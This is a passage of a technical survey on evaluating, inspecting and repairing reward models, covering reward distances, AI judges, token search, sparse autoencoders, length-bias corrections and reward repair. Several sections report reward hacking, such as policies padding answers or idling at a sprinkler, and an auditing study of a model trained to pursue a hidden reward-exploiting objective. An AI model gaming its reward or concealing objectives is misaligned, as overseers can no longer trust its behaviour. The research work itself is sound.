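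Other researchers have also questioned whether a single accuracy figure is enough. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers lack firm evidence that the usual test, accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, predicts a policy's performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that errors affect training in different ways, so a measure that treats every error as harmful is too coarse. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on six dimensions of preference and reports that the results correlate strongly with the quality of the models they train. It also finds that reward models often have difficulty representing several dimensions at once.

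### Why the training reward makes a poor test

In classic RLHF, a policy can be over-optimized against its training reward, and a high score then no longer means good answers. A separate reward model is a better test. A developer could set aside some of the human comparisons and train a second reward model on them, preferably from a different starting model, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They will still share any bias in the human judgments. If the developer keeps choosing the policy that scores highest on the second model, that model also becomes part of the training process.

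A policy's good behavior also doesn't show that the reward model learned alongside it is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) report in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a policy can behave well even when that reward model fails to train a new policy.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

A developer might also want to know how similar two objectives are, for instance after retraining a reward model on new data. One way is to train a policy on each and compare the results, but *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that this takes a lot of compute and doesn't separate faults in the reward from faults in the optimization.

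Subtracting one reward from another doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same ranking as rewards of 0, 100 and 200, although the numbers are far apart. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 are numerically close to 0, −0.01 and −0.02, but lead to the opposite ranking.

When actions come in sequence, rewards can also differ by potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. A robot might earn a bonus for approaching a can and lose it for moving away. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

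EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes these irrelevant differences first. It replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

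When a whole chat answer counts as one action, the adjustment subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which removes the constant missing from an implicit reward. In the three-answer example, if we weight the answers equally, the distance between the explicit reward and the well-trained policy's implicit reward is 0. A reward model that swapped B and C, scoring the answers 0, 2 and 1, would be at a distance of 0.5. The badly trained policy's implicit reward is at a distance of 0.99, which makes it almost the exact opposite of the true reward.

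Skalse and colleagues developed a family of distances called STARC that also takes account of how the environment responds to actions. One version replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

for some fixed policy $\pi$. This is the advantage $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, the quantity on which contrastive preference learning relies. The method then rescales both adjusted rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

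STARC also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's average total rewards under $R_1$ and $R_2$. If someone switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly, the loss under $R_1$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. A matching lower limit shows that a large distance always allows some harmful switch. EPIC provides neither guarantee for this kind of loss.

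In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC was less precise in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement. It estimated the distance between two equivalent rewards as about 0.90 instead of 0, though it still put five rewards in the expected order.

A developer can't use these distances to check whether a learned reward matches what people want, because that would require the true reward. They are more useful for comparing two learned rewards. Computing either distance also requires choosing which situations to count, which for a language model means a set of prompts and answers. Two reward models can agree on that set but disagree on the answers a future policy will write.

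### AI judges and human votes

AI judges have become the usual alternative to reward models for evaluating policies. Most of the win rates in the studies described so far come from AI judges, usually a version of GPT-4.

On RewardBench 2, the best reward model in mid-2025 beat the leading general-purpose judges overall, but not on every subject. The table gives scores in percent. "Staying on topic" tests whether the scorer can spot answers that drift from the question.

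| Scorer | Overall | Factual accuracy | Mathematics | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

Developers have released much stronger language models since then, so the ranking may have changed. Gemini's lead in mathematics fits the idea that a judge that can solve a problem can also check answers to it. That advantage should grow as models improve.

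Other tests also give mixed results. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters were competitive with ordinary reward models at picking the best of several finished answers. When guiding an answer as it was being written, they were consistently worse than reward models trained to score individual steps. *JudgeBench* (Tan et al., 2025) used difficult pairs in which one answer was objectively correct, and many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

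A judge's results also depend on how a developer asks for them. In Frick and colleagues' data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking of the 20 chatbots correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 under one prompt and 0.85 under another. Gera and colleagues found that the way of asking mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. A reward model avoids this problem because it gives scores in only one way. It is also easier to keep fixed, since a company can update or withdraw a judge that developers reach only through an API.

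For matters of taste, AI judges may be a poor substitute for people. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared AI judges with human panels on marketing ideas. The correlation between their rankings was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often changed the order of the models. Some judges also favored particular models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated Llama 3 405B comparatively highly. A reward model trained on the panels' choices might do better, but the benchmark doesn't test one.

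Most of these studies measure the alternatives against human votes, but voters can miss factual errors and reward an appealing style. Votes are also noisy, so it takes about 400 to show that people prefer one policy 55% of the time, and about 10,000, or $1,200 at 12 cents each, to show a preference of 51%. A reward model can score 10,000 pairs for very little money, but if it favors one policy's style by 2 points, adding prompts will only make the wrong result look more certain.

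Developers can use a reward model or judge for most comparisons and use human votes to measure its bias. If people and the reward model both compare the same 400 pairs, the difference between their results estimates how much the reward model favors one policy. *Creativity Benchmark* recommends running checks like this regularly and using judges from several companies. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is and how uncertain the final ranking is, whereas most earlier methods treated all judges as equally reliable.

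## Is a stored objective easier to inspect?

A stored reward is somewhat easier to inspect than a policy because it gives every answer a single score, which people can sort and compare. But the score comes without reasons, and researchers can search an implicit reward in much the same way.

Inspecting a reward means finding out which responses it scores highly, ideally before training a policy on it. Developers can do this with an explicit reward model, but DPO's implicit reward forms only as the policy trains.

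A reward may also be simpler than the policy trained on it, as in the earlier maze example. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expect this difference to grow because systems will become more capable while the complexity of human aims stays about the same.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method is now called exhaustive token search. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's about 256,000, including word fragments, code and emoji. Sorting the scores reveals each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, including ones that no policy would normally give.

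Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also scoring high. The lowest-scoring entries were mostly violent words and slurs for the Gemma-based model, and mostly broken code for the Llama-based one. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data.

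The team also compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million votes from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Kendall's tau averaged 0.29 between the models and the voters, and 0.55 between pairs of models. The voters ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Of some 7,500 items, the voters ranked "Black people" about 200th and the models ranked it about 6,600th. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the voters weren't a representative sample and could see pictures. But the models also disagreed with one another, with five ranking "Unconditional love" first and one ranking "Sports bra" first.

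Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten reward models when the question asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which explains much of the effect for "best" but not for "worst". How common a word is has little to do with either question, so Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the language model each reward model was built on.

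### Values from the starting model

The 2025 results gave only limited evidence that the starting model matters. Reward models with similar ranks on RewardBench scored tokens similarly, and after accounting for rank, the starting model explained little more. Much of the same team then tested the idea directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family".

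For a question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for a question about the worst thing. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.4 between two bell curves, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

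A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. For example, words about authority ranked higher in Llama-based models whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. That looks more like a tendency to score certain words highly than a judgment about what is good.

Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their starting models. To separate these two effects, the team trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. The team also trained pairs of models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the gap, and the team estimated that mitigating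 it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favored communion words more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model remained even after 106,000 comparisons. Two public reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases too.

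The difference was already present in the language models before any reward training. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions. It remains an open question how far this inheritance undermines the idea of a separate objective. The search still helped with inspection, because it revealed a difference that the models' high benchmark ranks had not.

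### Searching an implicit reward

The same study shows that this kind of search doesn't require an explicit reward model. The log-ratio formula for DPO's implicit reward works for any two language models, so Christian and colleagues used it to ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw log ratio fails because nearly all the tokens in a vocabulary are extremely unlikely answers. Dividing one tiny probability by another can give a huge ratio for a token that neither model would ever produce. The team therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama:

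$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The table shows the effect with made-up probabilities and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Gemma ($p$) | Llama ($q$) | Log ratio | Weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Stray piece of code | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

By the raw ratio, the code would look like the answer that Llama favors most. The weighting reduces its score almost to zero.

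To check the method, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". On prompts in the training format, the weighted ratio ranked all ten words highest. When the team compared the original Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

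A developer could apply the same formula to a DPO policy and its reference model. The search would take less compute than with an explicit reward model, because one pass through each language model gives the probability of every possible next token, while an explicit reward model needs a separate pass for each token.

But the weighting also hides part of the reward. If neither the policy nor the reference is likely to use a slur or a word for a minority group, that word's weighted score is close to zero, however much training changed its log ratio. An explicit reward model gives such words unweighted scores, which is how the 2025 study found the very low ones. The weighted ratio is therefore useful for finding how training changed what a policy says, but not which unlikely answers the reward would encourage in another policy.

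### Which cues the score depends on

Sorting answers by score shows which ones score highly, but not which part of the input produced the score. Michaud and colleagues studied this in simple games, using reward networks trained to predict the true reward. In one game, an agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. For each move, the network received one image from before and one from after.

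The researchers made saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. The correct rule depends on both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. The maps showed that the prediction depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. Because an agent standing on the goal hides it, the network could give 1 point whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with images that would never occur in the game.

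| Test image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Negative |

The shortcut gave nearly perfect predictions in the original game, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it. The network had also learned from exact rewards, which are much less noisy than human judgments.

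A developer can find a wrong rule in a learned reward without knowing how much harm it will do. When the researchers put goals in both corners, the learned reward was close to 0 for reaching one and slightly negative otherwise. A policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. But if the grid had contained an object that removed every goal, an agent trained on the learned reward would have gone straight to it.

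The submarine game Seaquest had a similar problem. The learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Hiding the display made the predicted rewards much noisier, but a policy trained on them scored 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can't predict policy behavior, because they weight every change in the output equally, even one that leaves the best policy the same.

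### Looking inside the network

Saliency maps work on images, where people can see what a group of pixels represents. In a language model, each hidden representation mixes many ideas in the same set of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express each representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature corresponds to one idea, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate it most.

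Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety, then used a sparse autoencoder to extract 16,384 features. For each feature $i$, they added up its activity in the preferred answers, $h_i^+$, and in the rejected answers, $h_i^-$, and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant to safety the features with the largest positive or negative scores were, and the researchers kept 32. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

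They also tested whether these features mattered. They used the features to find the training comparisons that were most informative about safety, reversed the labels on a small share of those, and trained new reward models. The new models were much worse at judging safety but hardly any worse at judging chat.

The labels still need checking. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the feature's score was 0.59, and by the formula a positive score means the feature was more active in the answers people preferred. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains the danger.

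Even with accurate labels, the remaining layers of the network can combine features in ways that are hard to follow. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed those layers. Their reward model, SARM, multiplies each feature's activity $z_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

In the version of SARM built on Llama 3 8B, at most 192 of 65,536 features contribute to any one score, so a developer can list exactly which features produced it. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM outperformed conventional reward models. But the list is only as clear as the features' labels, and one feature they call "calculations and programming" also responds to stories with a technical theme.

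Sparse autoencoders don't require an explicit reward model. *SparseRM* (2025) uses features from Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary chat model. Of the ten features it found most useful for judging truthfulness, four concerned whether a statement was correct. Developers can look for similar features in a DPO policy, but the policy has no final layer that adds them up into a reward.

### Rewards with readable parts

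Another approach is to build the reward from parts that people understand. Multi-objective reward models predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and wordiness, then combine them in a weighted sum. A developer can see, for example, that an answer lost points for wordiness. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such models need people to rate each quality separately, which is expensive, and that they don't explain how the network arrived at each rating.

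Wiliński and colleagues use even fewer parts in PARED, the July 2026 method that produced the rewards for adults and children described earlier. It represents each answer with eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the shares of five topics, and length. A simple classifier learns to distinguish expert answers from the policy's answers using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward therefore has 44 coefficients and a constant.

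Reading the coefficients exposed a flaw in the reward for adults, which favored longer answers. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the coefficients were 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. If only the length terms changed, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens would multiply the classifier's odds that an expert wrote it by about 11.

The policy exploited this when Wiliński and colleagues kept the reward fixed during training. Its average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert answers averaged 532. By the end, the policy's answers scored higher than the experts' about 92% of the time. Updating the reward as the policy trained kept the average length near 650 tokens.

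The reward is readable, but it can't capture anything the eight numbers leave out. If experts are better at admitting uncertainty, PARED can learn this only to the extent that it affects helpfulness, harmlessness, topic or length. Two of the eight numbers also come from a language model with 27 billion parameters, and how it produces them is as hard to inspect as in any other reward model.

### Searching a policy for a hidden objective

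Researchers can also look for objectives in the policy itself. For an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

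Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke unusual behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

The game shows that people can sometimes find an objective that isn't stored separately. But it involved one model with one planted objective, and the training data contained documents describing the errors, so the objective may have been easier to find than in a real case. The three successful teams also had access that outside auditors rarely get.

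An explicit reward model would have made some of this simpler. An auditor who suspected a bias toward chocolate could score the same recipe with and without it to see whether training rewards chocolate. The auditor would still have to study the policy to find out whether it had learned to add chocolate or to seek high scores in general.

### What a single score leaves out

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which makes it easy to sort thousands of answers or to test a suspicion by changing one detail and comparing the scores. But scoring every possible answer is practical only for very short answers. At 1,000 scores a second, it takes about two minutes to score every one-token answer in Llama's vocabulary and would take about 190 days to score every two-token answer.

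To search for longer answers, the 2025 team adapted a method from jailbreak research that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. In the small Gemma-based model, the best single-token answer to what the greatest thing ever is scored about 4.6. The search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a period after it. Many of the highest-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical strings with emoji. This kind of search can prove that a reward model overrates some strange answer, but it can't rule out worse cases.

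A score can also be hard to interpret. In these searches, the word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both a question about the greatest thing ever and one about the worst. If the model had learned hostility toward Jews, we would expect a high score on the second question. Low scores on both suggest that it had learned to penalize any mention of the group, perhaps because training examples that mentioned it were often hateful. A developer who had asked only the first question couldn't have distinguished hostility from a penalty on any mention. A policy trained on such a reward might avoid even ordinary questions about Jewish history.

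## Is it cheaper to patch a reward model than to collect preferences again?

Patching a reward model is cheaper when developers know what it gets wrong and a program can measure the mistake. For example, published methods can remove a preference for long answers without new human judgments. But DPO developers can also correct that flaw without new judgments, so keeping a reward model saves less than it seems to. Collecting new preferences is the better choice when nobody can describe the flaw precisely, or when the reward model was poor to begin with.

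### Removing a preference for length from a reward model

Suppose a developer adds filler sentences to some answers and finds that the reward model scores the padded versions higher. The simplest patch subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character, as Chen and colleagues did with implicit rewards. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 per character, so an extra 1,000 characters lowered an answer's score by 1 point. The right amount differs between reward models, and one model may overrate length more among short answers than among long ones.

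Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the amount from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the answer's true reward plus a bias that depends only on its length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

The program estimates the bias at a given length by averaging the scores of answers of about that length. Suppose a 500-character answer scores 2.0 and a 1,500-character answer to the same prompt scores 2.6. If answers of around 500 characters average 1.2 and answers of around 1,500 average 2.1, the method attributes 0.9 points to length. Subtracting that from the longer answer's 0.6-point lead puts the shorter answer 0.3 ahead. A more robust version replaces the average with a line fitted to answers of similar length, giving more weight to the closest lengths and less to outlying scores.

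Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The correction raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points and helped the most biased models most. Huang and colleagues then had policies write five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, labeled pairs with the corrected scores, and trained the policies on them with DPO. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model. If people had picked the best and worst of every five answers, they would have needed about 360,000 comparisons, which would have cost about $43,000 at 12 cents each.

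The method assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average. Where longer answers are better, it removes part of that real difference along with the bias. The AlpacaEval results can't fully rule this out, because the length-corrected win rate also discounts length. The RewardBench gains are more independent evidence.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, retrain the reward model instead. Their version has two linear heads in place of the usual one, with weights $W_Q$ for quality and $W_L$ for length, which give the scores $r^Q$ and $r^L$. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the comparisons and adds three terms to the loss:

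$$\big|\text{corr}(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \text{corr}(r^L, |y|) + \big|W_Q W_L^\top\big|$$

The first term penalizes any correlation between the quality score and length, the second rewards correlation between the length score and length, and the third keeps the two lists of weights from overlapping. The developer then discards the length score and trains a policy on the quality score.

*ODIN* trained its reward model on the same 22,065 comparisons as an ordinary one. Kendall's tau between reward score and answer length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When answers were about equally long, GPT-4 and human raters preferred the resulting policies to those trained with the ordinary reward model. A fixed length penalty helped less, but *ODIN* tested it in fewer experiments.

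On test pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, the corrected model still chose the longer one more than half the time, although its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. One possible reason is that training measured correlation across answers to many prompts, while accuracy depends on comparing two answers to the same prompt. A developer who checked only the correlation would conclude that the flaw was gone.

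### Removing it without a reward model

A DPO developer can put the length penalty in the loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this method. It starts from the usual objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and subtracts $\alpha|y|$ as well. Solving for the reward as before gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(y) + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

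The last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so the new loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\big]$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 per token and one answer is 300 tokens longer than the other, so length alone accounts for a gap of 3 points. If people preferred the longer answer, the loss is only 0.05 before training starts, and the pair hardly changes the policy. If they preferred the shorter one, the loss is 3.05 and the pair changes the policy a lot. The policy therefore learns mostly from choices that length can't explain. In tests on summaries and dialogue, the method improved win rates by up to 20% after controlling for length.

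The developer could also change the data. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of *ODIN*'s test pairs. If the training data had the same share, the developer would have to discard about 7,000 of the 22,065 comparisons to make longer and shorter winners equally common. This is crude, and *ODIN* cites earlier attempts to fix reward models by changing their data that either lowered accuracy or left much of the correlation with length. The developer could instead relabel the policy's own answers with a length-corrected implicit reward. Huang and colleagues' correction works on implicit rewards too.

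The table counts what each correction needs once the developer has chosen its settings.

| Correction | New human labels | Reward model runs | Policy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a length term from the scores | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Retrain the reward model with a separate length score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Put a length penalty in the DPO loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop or relabel pairs and repeat DPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
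| Collect new comparisons for a reward model | Thousands | 1 | 1 |
| Collect new comparisons for DPO | Thousands | 0 | 1 |

The reward model saves more when the developer has to search for good settings. To compare five values of $\alpha$ in the DPO loss, the developer has to train five policies. With a reward model, the developer can apply five corrections to the same stored scores, check them on held-out comparisons, and train one policy with the best. Accuracy on comparisons doesn't perfectly predict how good the final policy will be, so a careful developer may still train two or three. If the system uses best-of-n selection, the developer can use the corrected scores immediately, without training a policy.

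### Repairing a reward that someone wrote by hand

A developer may know that a reward leads to bad behavior without knowing which part of it to change. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a small set of preferences to find the correction. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), starts with a reward that a person wrote as a formula. It keeps this reward $\hat r$ fixed and learns a correction $g$ for each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows:

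$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = \hat r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward. A judge then chooses the better of two runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The program refits the correction to all the judgments so far.

The judgments alone don't determine which rewards to change. Suppose the written reward gives one run 10 points and another 4, but the judge prefers the second. The program could add 7 points to the second run or take 7 from the first. PBRR's loss favors taking them away:

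$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r + g) + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. The first term is the ordinary preference loss. The second discourages changes to the rewards of pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and the third discourages changes to the preferred run's reward in pairs that it ranks wrongly. Raising that run's reward would teach the policy to copy the reference policy, which may be mediocre. Both penalties weaken as more judgments are collected, so PBRR can still raise a reward that was too low.

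Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which a plausible written reward leads to bad behavior.

| Task | What the written reward did | What the policy learned | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignored the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin | Put the cost of treatment first | Saving money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
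| Merging traffic | Rewarded average speed | Blocking the on-ramp so that highway traffic kept moving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes as watered when the agent stood at a sprinkler | Staying at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR did much better than learning a reward from scratch on every task except traffic, where the two were level. In the tomato task, two rounds meant 722 comparisons, while the reward learned from scratch still had a basic flaw after 1,800. Runs with more visits to tomatoes were better in its training data, so it rewarded every visit, and the policy learned to stay beside one tomato. The researchers later ran the main experiment with nine random seeds. PBRR significantly beat every rival in at least one round on three tasks, and no rival significantly beat it once the preference comparisons had begun.

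At 12 cents each, the 722 comparisons would cost $87, and two rounds of the pandemic task would cost about $1,500. But these prices are for one-minute judgments, and a person would need much longer to compare two courses of a simulated pandemic. In the experiments, a program produced the labels from the true reward, with some random errors. In the tomato task, PBRR still worked with slightly noisier labels but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which would reduce a judge's accuracy on a typical clear case from 90% to 75%.

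PBRR also depends on the written reward containing useful information. When the researchers replaced that reward with a random neural network in the tomato task, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. They suggest learning from scratch in such cases.

To test whether the repaired rewards could be reused, the researchers trained new policies on them with different random seeds. Some learned rewards had failed this test in the work of McKinney and colleagues. The new policies did nearly as well as possible on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Longer training helped or made no difference on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made the policy worse on the insulin task. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. A reward that is safe only for a certain amount of training is less reusable than a stored objective should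 be, because a more capable optimizer might reach the reward's remaining errors sooner.

These experiments repaired hand-written formulas that had only a few mistakes, each with a clear cause. A reward model trained on comparisons may have many small errors spread across its network. Developers could add a learned correction to such a model in the same way, but the results don't show that a few hundred comparisons would be enough.

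A DPO developer can do something similar by continuing to train the policy on new comparisons, with the same reference model. The policy's implicit reward starts at its old values and changes to fit the new judgments, and the difference between the old and new rewards is the correction. But the developer can't fit and inspect this correction before changing the policy, and ordinary DPO lacks PBRR's terms for protecting the parts of the reward that were already right.

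### Lowering the reward in one small region

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have since tested part of their proposal for engineers to correct stored rewards. They learn the reward from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. Several small networks learn to compress and reconstruct the states an expert visited, and the system gives high rewards to states they reconstruct well. These sometimes include states no expert would visit, such as an odd motionless pose.

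A patch lowers the reward around one such state and leaves the networks alone. If $r_0(s)$ is the original reward, the patched reward is

$$r_P(s) = \text{clip}\big(r_0(s) - \lambda S(s)\big), \qquad S(s) = \min\Big(1, \sum_e \alpha_e(s)\sum_j \eta_j\, e^{-\|z_e(s)-c_j\|^2/2\sigma_j^2}\Big)$$

Each network $e$ turns the state $s$ into a short list of numbers $z_e(s)$ and has a weight $\alpha_e(s)$ in that state. Patch $j$ has a center $c_j$, a width $\sigma_j$ and a strength $\eta_j$, and $\lambda$ scales the total effect. Clipping keeps the result between zero and the maximum reward.

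Suppose there is one network and one patch, with a width of 1 and a strength of 0.8, and the original reward is 0.9 everywhere nearby. With $\lambda = 1$, the patch has these effects:

| Distance from center | Suppression | Patched reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

A program searches for states that have a high reward but break some rule, and proposes a patch for each. In the main tests, the rule was that every measurement of the state must fall within the range seen in the demonstrations. Before accepting a patch, the program runs a regression test, which checks that no state in the demonstrations loses any reward. If one does, the program narrows the patch and tries again, and it rejects the patch if even the narrowest version fails. A patch can pass because the program treats its effect as zero beyond about 3.7 widths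 from its center, where the effect is very small.

Malomgré and Simoens then trained simulated robots on the patched reward plus the task's own reward. The table shows average returns over five runs, where higher is better.

| Robot | Task reward only | With unpatched reward | With patched reward | With the rule checked at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 78 | 342 | 341 | 352 |
| Hopper | 3,459 | 3,540 | 3,544 | 3,349 |
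| Walker2d | 4,353 | 4,146 | 4,535 | 3,052 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,125 | 10,646 | 11,091 | 9,711 |
| Ant | 2,807 | 3,974 | 4,816 | 2,687 |

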